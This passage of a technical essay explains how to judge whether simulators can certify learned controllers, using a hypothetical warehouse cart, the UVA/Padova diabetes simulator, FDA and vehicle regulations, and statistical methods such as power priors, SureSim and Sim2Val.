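The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) has since reported a similar flight. It says its team trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, tested it in simulation and in the laboratory, and sent it to a small satellite already in orbit. The network then controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit without human help. The announcement gives no flight date, settling time or pointing error, so readers cannot compare its accuracy with LeLaR's.

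The two projects also used their safeguards differently. The AFRL satellite carried a "watchdog" to detect unfamiliar situations and "guardrails" to intervene near safety limits. Both ran in *shadow mode*: they processed live data and the team recorded their responses, but the satellite did not act on them. Shadow mode is a good way to find out how often a new safeguard would raise a false alarm. But unlike LeLaR's Safety Cage, neither system could have stopped a bad command on that flight.

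### Certificates from a simulator

Neither satellite team reports a formal bound on how often its controller would fail, even in simulation. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) proposes Curr-ES, a method that produces such a bound during training. Curr-ES builds on the statistical check that Curcio and colleagues applied to the simulated walking and hopping robots.

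Curr-ES begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe if a simplified model of the machine holds. It trains a network on a sample of starting states from this region, then tests the network on new random ones. If the network breaks a safety limit or performs too poorly, Curr-ES adds the failed cases to the training set and resumes training. Once the network passes, Curr-ES enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process. If it can't find a network that passes, it returns to the last network that did and tries another direction.

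The final network is certified, with 99% confidence, to fail in at most 1% of the scenarios that the simulator draws from the final region. A test of fixed length would need 459 simulated runs without a failure to show this, by the formula used for the cart's clean runs. Four other learned controllers, all trained with domain randomization, did not pass. Even in the small initial region, they broke safety limits in 3% to 14% of scenarios when balancing a pole on a cart, and in 5% to 48% when flying a drone.

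The certified region grew to 6 times its initial size for the pole and 224 times for the drone. If these are ratios of volume, both regions grew by an average of about 57% in each direction, and the drone's ratio is larger because its state has 12 variables while the pole's has 4.

The researchers then tested some of the controllers on real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. A version of Curr-ES trained with sensor and motor noise did best. On the pole, it settled within 86 of the 1,000 control steps in every reported run, while the simple controller usually took more than 900. On the drone, it followed the course most accurately, and the simple controller failed when the fan was on. The four other learned controllers never ran on the hardware, so these tests don't show whether the certified networks would have done better.

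The certificate covers runs of a fixed length, with starting states and disturbances drawn from the simulator's distributions. It does not cover the hardware. In the paper's tests, two drone networks that had passed the check for the initial region still failed to complete the course in a second, more detailed simulator. The final networks completed it. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger certified region is essential for transfer, but the final networks had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the difference.

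For the cart, a failure rate of 1% would be ten times the rate the operator hopes to claim. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 4,600 simulated runs without a failure, which a computer could finish overnight. But if every simulated floor is dry, those runs provide no evidence about the oily floor.

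## Judging whether a simulator can be believed

Thousands of clean simulated runs are only as trustworthy as the simulator that produced them. The cart's operator has to judge the simulator with very little real driving for comparison. *Simulator credibility* is justified trust in a simulator's output for one stated use. Engineers establish it through three kinds of check.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

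*Verification* checks that the program solves its own equations correctly. A cart that brakes from 3 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop. Suppose a simulator moves the cart in small time steps, and in each step it lowers the speed first and then moves the cart at the lower speed. With steps of a tenth of a second, the simulated cart stops in 2.10 metres, which is 15 centimetres too short. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error shrinks to 1.5 centimetres. Engineers can find this mistake without a real cart by shortening the step until the stopping distance barely changes.

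*Validation* compares the equations with reality. A program with no numerical error would still give a stopping distance of 2.25 metres if its equations left out the 0.2 seconds before the brakes start to work. The real cart rolls another 60 centimetres in that time. Somebody has to measure a real cart, or at least its brakes, to discover the delay.

*Uncertainty quantification* means calculating how far off the answer could be because the inputs are not known exactly. If the technician's figure for the cart's braking is 3.4, give or take 0.2, the braking distance from 3 metres per second is between 1.25 and 1.41 metres. That range covers only the uncertainty somebody entered, so it leaves out the forgotten delay.

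A simulator is always validated for a particular use. The cart's simulator may be good enough for planning a delivery timetable but too crude for deciding how late the cart can brake. The simulator behind the satellite controller LeLaR predicted the final pointing error well, but the settling time it predicted was only about half the actual one.

A simulator can rank controllers perfectly and still misstate how often they fail. Suppose three versions of the cart's network collide in 1, 2 and 4 of every 1,000 real runs, but in 1, 2 and 4 of every 10,000 simulated runs. An engineer could use the simulator to choose the best version, but an operator who used it to tell the staff how many collisions to expect would underestimate them by a factor of ten.

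### Three hundred virtual patients

The best-documented case of a regulator trusting a simulator concerns the programs that control insulin pumps. Before 2008, regulators required developers to test these programs in animals before testing them in people. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) cites one system that was tested in 8 dogs and then 10 people. Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova argued that a large simulation would cover the differences between patients better than a few animals could.

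Their data came from an unrelated study of "youth pills" in elderly people. In that study, 204 people without diabetes ate a meal, and researchers used chemically labelled glucose to estimate separately how fast glucose arrived from the gut, how fast the body made it and how fast the tissues used it up. Earlier simulators described only an average patient, but with these measurements the team could fit a model to each person and see how people differed.

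To represent type 1 diabetes, the team removed the body's own insulin production from the model and added insulin delivered under the skin. No comparable measurements existed for people with the disease, so the team shifted some of the averages, for example by raising baseline glucose production, and kept the variation between individuals that it had found in people without diabetes.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting simulator. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each defined by different values of the model's parameters. A program under test receives a patient's glucose readings only through a simulated sensor with a time lag, a calibration error and random noise, modelled on three commercial devices. Its commands go to a simulated pump, modelled on two commercial ones, that delivers insulin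 in discrete steps, and the insulin then takes time to reach the blood.

The team checked the virtual patients against several kinds of real data, including measurements of how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different people, glucose records from children with diabetes, and records from experiments in which researchers deliberately lowered adults' glucose to a moderate degree.

On 18 January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of insulin control programs. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) reports that on 17 April the agency approved the first human trial based entirely on simulated tests. By August 2014, developers from about 16 projects had tested 140 versions of their programs on the simulator.

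### The missing lows

*The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that the human trials then produced far more episodes of low blood glucose than the virtual patients had. The simulator had underestimated the danger of giving too much insulin, which is the worst common error such a device makes.

Part of the explanation was that the 2008 equations left out a mechanism. Insulin can act more strongly when glucose is already low, so a person's glucose may then fall faster than the equations predicted. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the changes made in the 2013 version. Insulin's effect on the tissues now grows as glucose drops below the patient's baseline, and levels off at 60 milligrams per decilitre. The new version also includes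 glucagon, a hormone that raises low glucose by making the liver release more.

The team also lowered the simulated patients' average baseline glucose from 140 to 120 milligrams per decilitre, in line with the targets in recent trials, so glucose has less far to fall before it becomes too low. It calculated meal doses by rules closer to those doctors use, and it discarded randomly generated patients whose physiology was implausible.

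The problem could hardly have shown up in the original data, because people without diabetes don't normally become hypoglycaemic after a meal. The 204 volunteers' glucose therefore never fell into the range where the equations were wrong. For the glucagon model, the team used data from a different group of people without diabetes, in whom researchers had lowered glucose by injecting insulin.

Visentin and colleagues then compared both versions with a trial in which 24 adults with type 1 diabetes each spent two 22-hour periods in hospital. Each stay included a dinner and a breakfast, which gave 96 records of glucose after a meal. For each record, the researchers gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real person and kept the one whose glucose curve fitted best. The doctoral thesis by Visentin gives the totals:

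| Measure | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
| Episodes below 70 mg/dL | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Episodes above 180 mg/dL | 72 | 67 | 61 |

The 2008 version's mean glucose was within 1 milligram per decilitre of the true value, but it missed about half of the lows. It would have passed a validation based on average glucose alone. The 2013 version produced close to the right number of lows but overstated the time spent in them by about half. In a safety test, overstating the risk is better than understating it, though it could lead a developer to reject a good program.

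The comparison favored both versions, because the researchers picked each virtual adult after seeing the real curve. A good match therefore proves only that at least one of the 100 virtual adults can behave like the real patient. A developer who tests a program on all 100 also needs lows to be as common among them as among real patients, which a good match doesn't prove.

The amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers also differed by 67% on average between the real person and the matched virtual one, although some of the real settings were probably poor. No single virtual adult could reproduce both the dinner and the breakfast of the same person. The insulin doses came from the trial records, so no control program was responding to the simulated glucose. In normal use, a program would set the doses, and an error in the glucose would change the next dose.

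All this strengthens the case against the 2008 version, which missed half of the lows even with such help. The case for the 2013 version is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the people who made the comparison had also built the simulator.

### What the FDA had accepted

The acceptance let the simulator replace trials in dogs, but not in humans. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". The acceptance also covered only certain insulin treatments, and Dalla Man and colleagues point out that both versions of the simulator were validated and accepted for a single meal.

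Users could simulate a whole day, but not realistically. A virtual patient who ate the same meal three times produced the same curve three times, whereas a real person's response to insulin changes during the day. The model also left out exercise. Simulating a new pump's first days at home, when starting doses are uncertain, was therefore well outside the accepted use.

Extending the simulator from a single meal to a full day took more real data. *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) fitted the model directly to 141 day-long records from 47 people with type 1 diabetes. According to the thesis, the fit was unsatisfactory until the model let insulin sensitivity differ between breakfast and the later meals. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) built such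 daily changes into a new version of the simulator.

Researchers have since used the simulator for quite different questions, including whether people can safely choose their insulin doses from a continuous glucose sensor without a confirming finger-prick. A trial large enough to catch the sensor's rare large errors would have been almost impossible, so the Padova and Virginia teams simulated 40,000 combinations of physiology and behaviour. Cobelli lists the FDA's 2016 approval of this use of a Dexcom sensor among the simulator's applications. The 2008 acceptance was not enough to show that the simulator could be believed on this question, because the answer also depended on a new model of patient behaviour, including how often patients check their glucose and whether they notice when it is low.

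### How the FDA grades a simulation

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard that gives a general method for judging whether a simulator can be believed. The FDA based its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, on that standard. The guidance's recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

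An assessment starts from the *question of interest*, the decision somebody has to make. The *context of use* states what the simulator will contribute to that decision and what other evidence there will be. *Model risk* combines how much the decision depends on the simulator with how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the stricter the *credibility goals*, which the team should set before it compares simulation with reality.

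Applied to two uses of the cart's simulator, with invented goals, the method might give:

| Step | Empty aisles | Aisles with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Can the cart stop short of shelves from 3 metres per second? | Can it stop short of people who step out? |
| Context of use | Simulated stops supplement 50 real ones | Simulated stops are almost the only evidence |
| Harm from a wrong answer | A damaged shelf | A serious injury |
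| Model risk | Low | High |
| Credibility goal | Within 20 centimetres of real stops with one typical load | Within 5 centimetres for all loads and floor conditions, including stops for a moving dummy |

V&V 40 divides credibility into 13 factors, so a team can't use strength in one area to hide weakness in another. The factors include software quality, numerical error, the range of conditions in the validation tests, and the relevance of those tests to the actual use. If the simulator misses a credibility goal, the team can improve it, restrict its use, or collect other evidence so they rely on it less.

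The method also helps to judge the FDA's 2008 decision more fairly, although the standard didn't exist until ten years later. The agency relied heavily on the simulator, since there were no animal tests, but it was deciding only whether a trial could start in a hospital. In the trial that Visentin and colleagues used, for example, staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes when a low seemed imminent. A simulator that missed half of the lows was probably good enough for that decision, but it would have been a poor basis for sending people home with the pump.

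The framework doesn't determine whether the cart's goal should be 5 centimetres or 8, and a manufacturer in a hurry has the same reason to choose a lenient goal as to choose an optimistic prior. Setting the goal in advance and showing it to the regulator at least makes the choice visible. The guidance also covers only physics-based and mechanistic models. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, so it doesn't cover a simulator that is itself a neural network.

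### Rules for automated driving

Since September 2022, European Union Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they can show that the whole chain of simulation tools is credible. It lists five properties to assess: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, how much training their users need, and how well they suit the vehicle's intended roads and conditions. UN Regulation 171, on systems that assist a human driver, has applied since 2024 and contains a similar assessment.

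On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires "validated virtual testing environments", a documented safety case and monitoring after the vehicles enter service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum prepared both a UN Regulation, under which the countries that apply it recognize each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only when a country writes it into national law.

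The new UN Regulation may not yet be in force. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would take effect about a month after adoption, but the treaty behind UN Regulations normally gives member countries six months to object, which would delay it until early 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed technical regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests together, so simulation alone would not be enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on a manufacturer's overall safety argument rather than explicit performance figures. That approach suits a technology that varies so much between companies, but it leaves manufacturers and approval authorities to judge much of how closely a simulator must match the road. A separate guidance document with worked examples was still under revision this year.

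### Correlation and ranking

Robotics researchers often have several controllers and want to know whether a simulator would sort them correctly. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed judging a simulator by two numbers. Suppose the operator has four candidate networks for the cart and knows how often each completes a delivery:

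| Network | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 45% |
| D | 40% | 20% |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. For these networks it is 0.98, although the simulator understates every success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. An error that shifts or stretches all the scores together does not affect the correlation.

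The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how much the simulator's ranking mistakes matter. For each network, it takes the largest real difference in success between that network and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these values over all the networks. Here the simulator wrongly puts B ahead of A, and their real success rates differ by 0.05, so the result is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.025. If the simulated scores of A and D were swapped, it would be about 0.34.

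Both numbers can make a simulator look better than it is. The high correlation in the example comes mostly from C and D, which the operator would never deploy. Between A and B, the only serious candidates, the simulator has the order backwards and the correlation is −1. Rank violation barely reflects differences in rare failures. If a simulator ranks a network that collides once in 100 runs above one that collides once in 10,000, the penalty is less than 0.01, because both networks succeed at least 99% of the time. These measures are useful for choosing among controllers that often fail at their task, as those on most research robots do. They are of little use for a cart that is supposed to collide less than once in 1,000 runs.

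Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real success for several robot policies, after matching the simulator's images and arm movements to the real robots. Methods such as SureSim, which use simulation to make an estimate for one controller more precise, instead need simulated and real results to agree on individual trials.

### Simulators learned from video

Writing a simulator by hand is slow, especially for cloth, liquids or cluttered shelves. A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings instead. Given a camera image and the robot's next movements, it generates a video of what it predicts will happen. The controller receives this video as if it came from a real camera and chooses its next action.

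*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tested this approach using Google's video generator Veo. The team compared the generated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. It also helped the team find unsafe behaviour, which is a less demanding use because a generated accident can be checked and a false one wastes only some time.

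A simulator's scores are less trustworthy than its ranking of policies. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its world model preserved the order of the policies but tended to underrate actions like those in its training data and overrate unfamiliar ones. An untried controller is likely to produce unfamiliar actions on its first day, so this bias would favour behaviour that nobody has checked.

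Video models may be especially unreliable on rare physical failures. Suppose a badly stacked pallet slides off the cart in one sharp turn out of 1,000. A dataset of 10,000 such turns would contain about ten accidents, or none if someone had removed the failed runs before training, as people often do with robot demonstrations. A model trained to produce likely video will then tend to show the pallet staying in place, and the video will look convincing. A physics simulator can omit the sliding too, but an engineer can read its equations and see that it treats pallets as fixed to the cart, whereas nobody can read a video model's weights that way.

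Checking the generated runs can introduce more errors. Quevedo and colleagues used a model that interprets images and text to decide whether each run had succeeded. If such a model fails to detect a crushed box, it may count a failed delivery as a success.

### Validating without a record

All these checks eventually need the real data that a cold start lacks. If the operator had 3,000 real runs to validate the simulator, those runs would support a claim about the cart directly. Without them, the simulator looks unproven too. This objection is serious, but it has three partial answers.

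Engineers can test the components before the network drives the cart. They can measure the brakes on a rig, the laser on a bench and the floor's grip by dragging a weighted wheel across it. Viceconti and colleagues describe this approach for the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. These wires can break after years of bending. Engineers measured how much bending the wires withstand in a laboratory and how much they actually bend in patients. They then simulated how long the wires would last in many virtual patients, so they didn't have to wait years for real wires to break.

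But testing components separately can miss failures caused by their effects on each other. Hard braking may tip the cart forward so that its laser points at the floor and falsely detects an obstacle, and neither the brake rig nor the laser bench would show this. Component tests also cover only the failures somebody thought of. For example, the model of the wires predicts fractures but not infections.

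Data from similar systems can help, as long as those systems have experienced the dangerous state. The diabetes simulator was accurate about average glucose because people with and without diabetes digest a meal in much the same way. It was wrong about lows, which the volunteers had never experienced. Checking it against data from adults whose glucose was deliberately lowered did not prevent the error, because a model can reproduce how glucose changes during an induced low and still underestimate how often lows occur in ordinary use. Another warehouse's logs have the same weakness if its carts never braked hard on a wet floor.

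Supervised trials produce the missing data at a tolerable risk. The operator can use the cart's slow test stops to check the simulator as well as the filter by writing down the simulator's prediction before each stop. This greatly weakens the objection, because the simulator has to justify only the next step at each stage, with people ready to intervene, rather than the whole deployment in advance. The FDA's 2008 decision was a step of this kind.

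Some developers would still test these insulin programs in animals before people, although *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* says that nobody has used animal experiments to design them since 2008. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system*, which tested one in rats, argues that simulations can't include every disturbance and need validation in living animals before human trials. Viceconti and colleagues in effect argue that an animal is also a model. A rat with artificially induced diabetes may differ from a patient as much as a good simulation does, so both should be judged by how well they predict what happens in people.

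Supervision has its own limits. Slow stops don't reveal brakes that overheat after a series of fast ones. When hospital staff treat an episode of low blood sugar, they cut it short, so the record understates how long it would have lasted at home. The diabetes trial also included only 48 hospital stays. Even if these had been independent and a given severe event had never occurred, they would have ruled out only rates above about 6% per stay.

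Simulated rates of rare events are hard to check against real data. Viceconti and colleagues recommend simulation especially for severe failures that a trial of about 100 patients would probably miss, but such a trial is also too small to check the simulated frequency. Suppose the cart's simulated collision rate is 1 in 10,000 runs and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance of no collisions in 1,000 real runs would be 90% if the simulator were right, and is still 37% at the true rate. A collision-free record of that length would therefore do little to reveal the tenfold error.

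## Combining simulated and real trials

The cart's operator can learn from simulated runs but can't simply pool them with real ones, because the real record may be too short to expose the simulator's errors. Statisticians have two ways to limit the effect of those errors. They can count each simulated run as a small fraction of a real one, or they can run some trials both in simulation and on the real cart and correct the simulated results for the average difference.

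### Counting simulated runs at a discount

Ibrahim and Chen introduced the *power prior* in 2000 to bring data from an earlier study into a new one, as *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains. For the cart, the simulated runs take the place of the earlier study. The analyst computes their likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated results for each possible collision rate, and raises it to a weight w between 0 and 1:

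prior ∝ (likelihood of the simulated runs)^w × initial prior

A weight of 0 discards the simulation, and a weight of 1 treats every simulated run as real.

Suppose the cart collides twice in 10,000 simulated runs. For a collision rate x, the likelihood is proportional to x²(1 − x)^9998. Raising it to the power 0.01 gives x^0.02 (1 − x)^99.98, which is the likelihood of 100 runs with 0.02 collisions. The simulated rate is still 2 in 10,000, but it carries as much evidence as 100 runs. With a beta prior, the analyst adds 0.02 to the prior's collision count and 99.98 to its count of clean runs.

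An analyst who starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gets very different answers depending on the weight:

| Weight | The simulation counts as | Probability, before any real run, of a rate below 1/1000 | Clean real runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.1% | 2,990 |
| 0.01 | 100 runs, 0.02 collisions | 9% | 2,930 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 runs, 0.2 collisions | 55% | 2,370 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 runs, 1 collision | 96% | 0 |
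| 1 | 10,000 runs, 2 collisions | 99.7% | 0 |

At a weight of 0.01, 10,000 simulated runs save the operator about 60 real ones. At 0.5, they replace real testing altogether.

### When the real runs disagree

Suppose the cart then collides twice in 1,000 real runs, ten times the simulated rate. Based on the real runs alone, the probability that its collision rate is below 1/1000 is 8%. Including the simulated runs at a weight of 0.01 raises that probability to 10%. Including them at full weight raises it to 98.5%, because the 10,000 simulated runs understate the collision rate and far outnumber the 1,000 real ones.

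The analyst can detect this conflict by calculating how likely the real record would be if the simulator were right. At the simulated rate, two or more collisions in 1,000 runs would happen less than 2% of the time, so seeing that many is a good reason to cut the weight. The check is weak with fewer runs, because even a cart that collides far more often than the simulator predicts will probably have no collisions in its early runs.

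Clinical statisticians have studied what happens when the weight is wrong. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* works through a trial of a medical device that should pass only if fewer than 12% of patients suffer a certain complication. In a small earlier trial, 5 out of 100 patients had it. If the true rate is 12%, a new trial of 150 patients, judged alone, wrongly passes the device about 2% of the time. Under the same decision rule, counting the earlier trial at full weight raises that to about 27%. The tutorial says the trial's planners should fix the weight before they see any new data.

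Planners can also decide in advance on a rule for weighting the simulated data. Kiagias, Russo and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Augmented Clinical Trials in TB Therapeutic Vaccination*, used such a rule to add simulated patients to a tuberculosis trial. They estimated the vaccine's effect separately in the simulated and real patients, then calculated the probability that the effect was lower in the real patients. When this probability is near 0.5, the two groups agree and the simulated patients get their full permitted weight. As it approaches 0 or 1, their weight falls to zero.

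The rule added about 25 simulated patients to each group of 75 "physical" ones. Another 25 real patients would have narrowed the range of uncertainty by roughly 13%, but adding the simulated patients slightly widened it in the group without the vaccine. The "physical" patients were also computer-generated, so the exercise tests the method but provides no evidence about the simulator.

*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a similar rule for a trial of heart leads. The rule is designed to favour a simulator that predicts too many failures over one that predicts too few. The cart's operator should likewise discount an optimistic simulator more heavily than a pessimistic one.

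### How much a simulator can be worth

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts new real outcomes. For an outcome with two possibilities, such as a delivery that succeeds or fails, the best weight is

w = 1/(2ND + 1)

where N is the number of simulated runs and D measures how far the simulated success rate is from the real one. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and is zero if the rates are equal.) The simulation then counts as wN runs, which can never exceed 1/(2D).

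If 90% of simulated deliveries succeed but only 85% of real ones do, D is about 0.011, so the simulation is worth at most 46 real deliveries, even if you run a million simulated ones. If the real success rate is 80%, the limit falls to about 14. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it is only a rough guide for events as rare as collisions. Reznik also finds that using a large, incompatible dataset at full weight is far worse than using no outside data.

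Analysts can also estimate the weight from the data, together with the success rate. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this method can discard the outside data completely but can never use them in full, even when the two datasets agree. According to *ANPP* (2024), any discrepancy drives the estimated weight towards zero as the datasets grow. This shrinkage may be desirable because, as Reznik points out, the best weight should also fall as the simulation grows, to keep the number of borrowed runs near its limit.

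All these methods need real results, because D depends on the real success rate and a test for conflict compares real results with simulated ones. Before the first real run, the operator can only choose a weight by judgement, perhaps based on how well the simulator predicted an earlier cart. Doubling the weight does little harm in Reznik's analysis, so a rough estimate of D is good enough. But the weights in the table differ by a factor of 100, and no data from this warehouse can yet rule out the highest or the lowest.

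### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

The other approach doesn't require a judgement about how far to trust the simulator. The operator draws 40 deliveries at random from those the cart will have to make, and runs each one both in the warehouse and in simulation, with the same route, load and obstacles. The simulator also runs thousands of other deliveries drawn in the same way. The *prediction-powered* estimate of the real success rate is

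mean of all the simulated runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose 92% of the deliveries in the large simulated set succeed. In the 40 pairs, the real cart succeeds 34 times (85%) and the simulated one 38 times (95%). The real cart's rate is 10 percentage points lower, so the estimate is 92% − 10 points = 82%. This is below the real cart's 85% because the simulated cart did better on these 40 deliveries than on the large set, which suggests that the 40 were slightly easier than usual.

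If the simulator is consistently too optimistic by 10 points, or by 50, the paired runs reveal this and the correction removes it. On average over repeated samples, the estimate is right however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator can still make the estimate less precise, because the differences between real and simulated results may vary more than the real results do. The remedy is to give the simulation an adjustable weight λ:

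real mean + λ × (mean of the large simulated set − simulated mean over the pairs)

With λ = 0 the simulation has no effect, and with λ = 1 this is the estimate above. If simulation is unlimited, the mean of the large set is known exactly, and the variance of the estimate from n pairs is

(σ_R² − 2λρσ_Rσ_S + λ²σ_S²)/n

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is the correlation between them within pairs. The best choice, λ = ρσ_R/σ_S, gives a variance of (1 − ρ²)σ_R²/n. Real trials alone would give σ_R²/n, so simulation reduces the variance by the squared correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is 25%, and 75 paired trials are as precise as 100 real ones without simulation. A correlation of 0.9 would save 81% of the real trials, and 0.3 only 9%.

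These savings depend on choosing the right λ. If real and simulated scores vary equally and the analyst leaves λ at 1, a correlation of 0.5 saves nothing, and a lower correlation makes the estimate less precise than using real trials alone. Running more simulations can't compensate for a low correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) distinguishes the noise caused by a limited number of predictions, here the simulated runs, from the noise in the differences between real and predicted results, and more simulation removes only the first kind.

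### SureSim: 60 real objects and a robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this correction to a robot arm. Its method, SureSim, leaves λ at 1 and calculates a confidence interval that is valid even with few trials.

The experiments tested two learned controllers on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and was tested on whether it could handle other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each real attempt received a score from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between.

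To pair the simulated and real trials, the team made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and copied the robot, cameras, table and background into the simulator. They used the same random seed for both trials because a diffusion policy can move differently each time it runs. For each real starting position, they averaged the results of 20 simulated attempts from points within a 2-centimetre square, since a tiny shift can turn a success into a failure. The additional simulated trials used up to 2,100 objects from a public library.

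Each estimate used 60 paired trials, and the team repeated it with 100 different random selections:

| Test | Average real score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. In the first two tests, the variances of the paired differences imply that ideal savings would have been about 48% and 35%. Much of the shortfall probably comes from using an interval that is valid for small samples, because a difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score.

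The last test is closest to the cart's situation. Without the hardest starting position, π0 nearly always succeeded, so the simulator had little variation left to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores, and adding simulated trials gave no advantage over real trials alone.

The additional objects are a weakness of the experiment because the method assumes that they come from the same population as the real ones, and no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the second test, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. Its average real score was 0.83, so the combined estimate is about 0.78. The lower figure is better if the library represents what the robot will handle, but if the 120 real objects do, the library has introduced an error that the pairs can't correct.

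### Sim2Val: replaying real drives

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, applies the same principle to road vehicles under its older name, *control variates*. Pairing real and simulated trials was easier for the researchers because their simulator reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives, so they could compare a drive with a simulation of the same drive under the same driving policy.

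In 138 events at intersections, the closest the car came to another vehicle in reality had a correlation of 0.995 with the closest it came in the reconstruction. Adding 781 simulated events reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%, which made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real events. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 69.5% for distance and by 74.3% for how well the car kept to the centre of its lane.

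Luo and colleagues also tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but only 150 pairs remained for the estimate, so the variance fell by 6%. The large reductions in variance for driving therefore depend on a simulator that reproduces individual drives, and an operator can't assume similar reductions for a different machine.

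Badithela and colleagues question Sim2Val's confidence intervals, which rely on a variance estimated from the pairs. They tested the intervals with one version of a simulator in place of real trials, so that the true average was known. The intervals missed that average more often than they should have, and the miss rate rose as the team added simulated trials.

### The first few pairs

Before the first paired trial, there is no correction, so the prediction-powered estimate is just the simulator's average. The first pairs may not help much either, because the analyst has to use them to estimate the adjustable weight λ as well as the success rate. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced this weight, calls the result "never worse than classical inference". *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only when there are many pairs.

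For scores that follow a bell curve, the tuned estimate provably beats real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. The threshold is 0.5 with 6 pairs and 0.1 with 102. The robot in the Sim2Val test had 200 pairs, for a threshold of 0.071, and its correlation was 0.073, so simulation could barely have helped. An operator with ten pairs can't measure the correlation well enough to know whether the cart's exceeds the threshold.

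SureSim draws its real trials at random from the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. But a careful operator starts the cart slowly in empty aisles, and pairs from those runs correct the simulator only for those conditions. The operator can still estimate the success rate for that stage and collect new pairs before moving on to busier aisles. The operator also needs new pairs after retraining the network, although Luo and colleagues point out that logs from an earlier controller can replace the simulator if the earlier controller's results correlate with the new one's.

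### Rare harm

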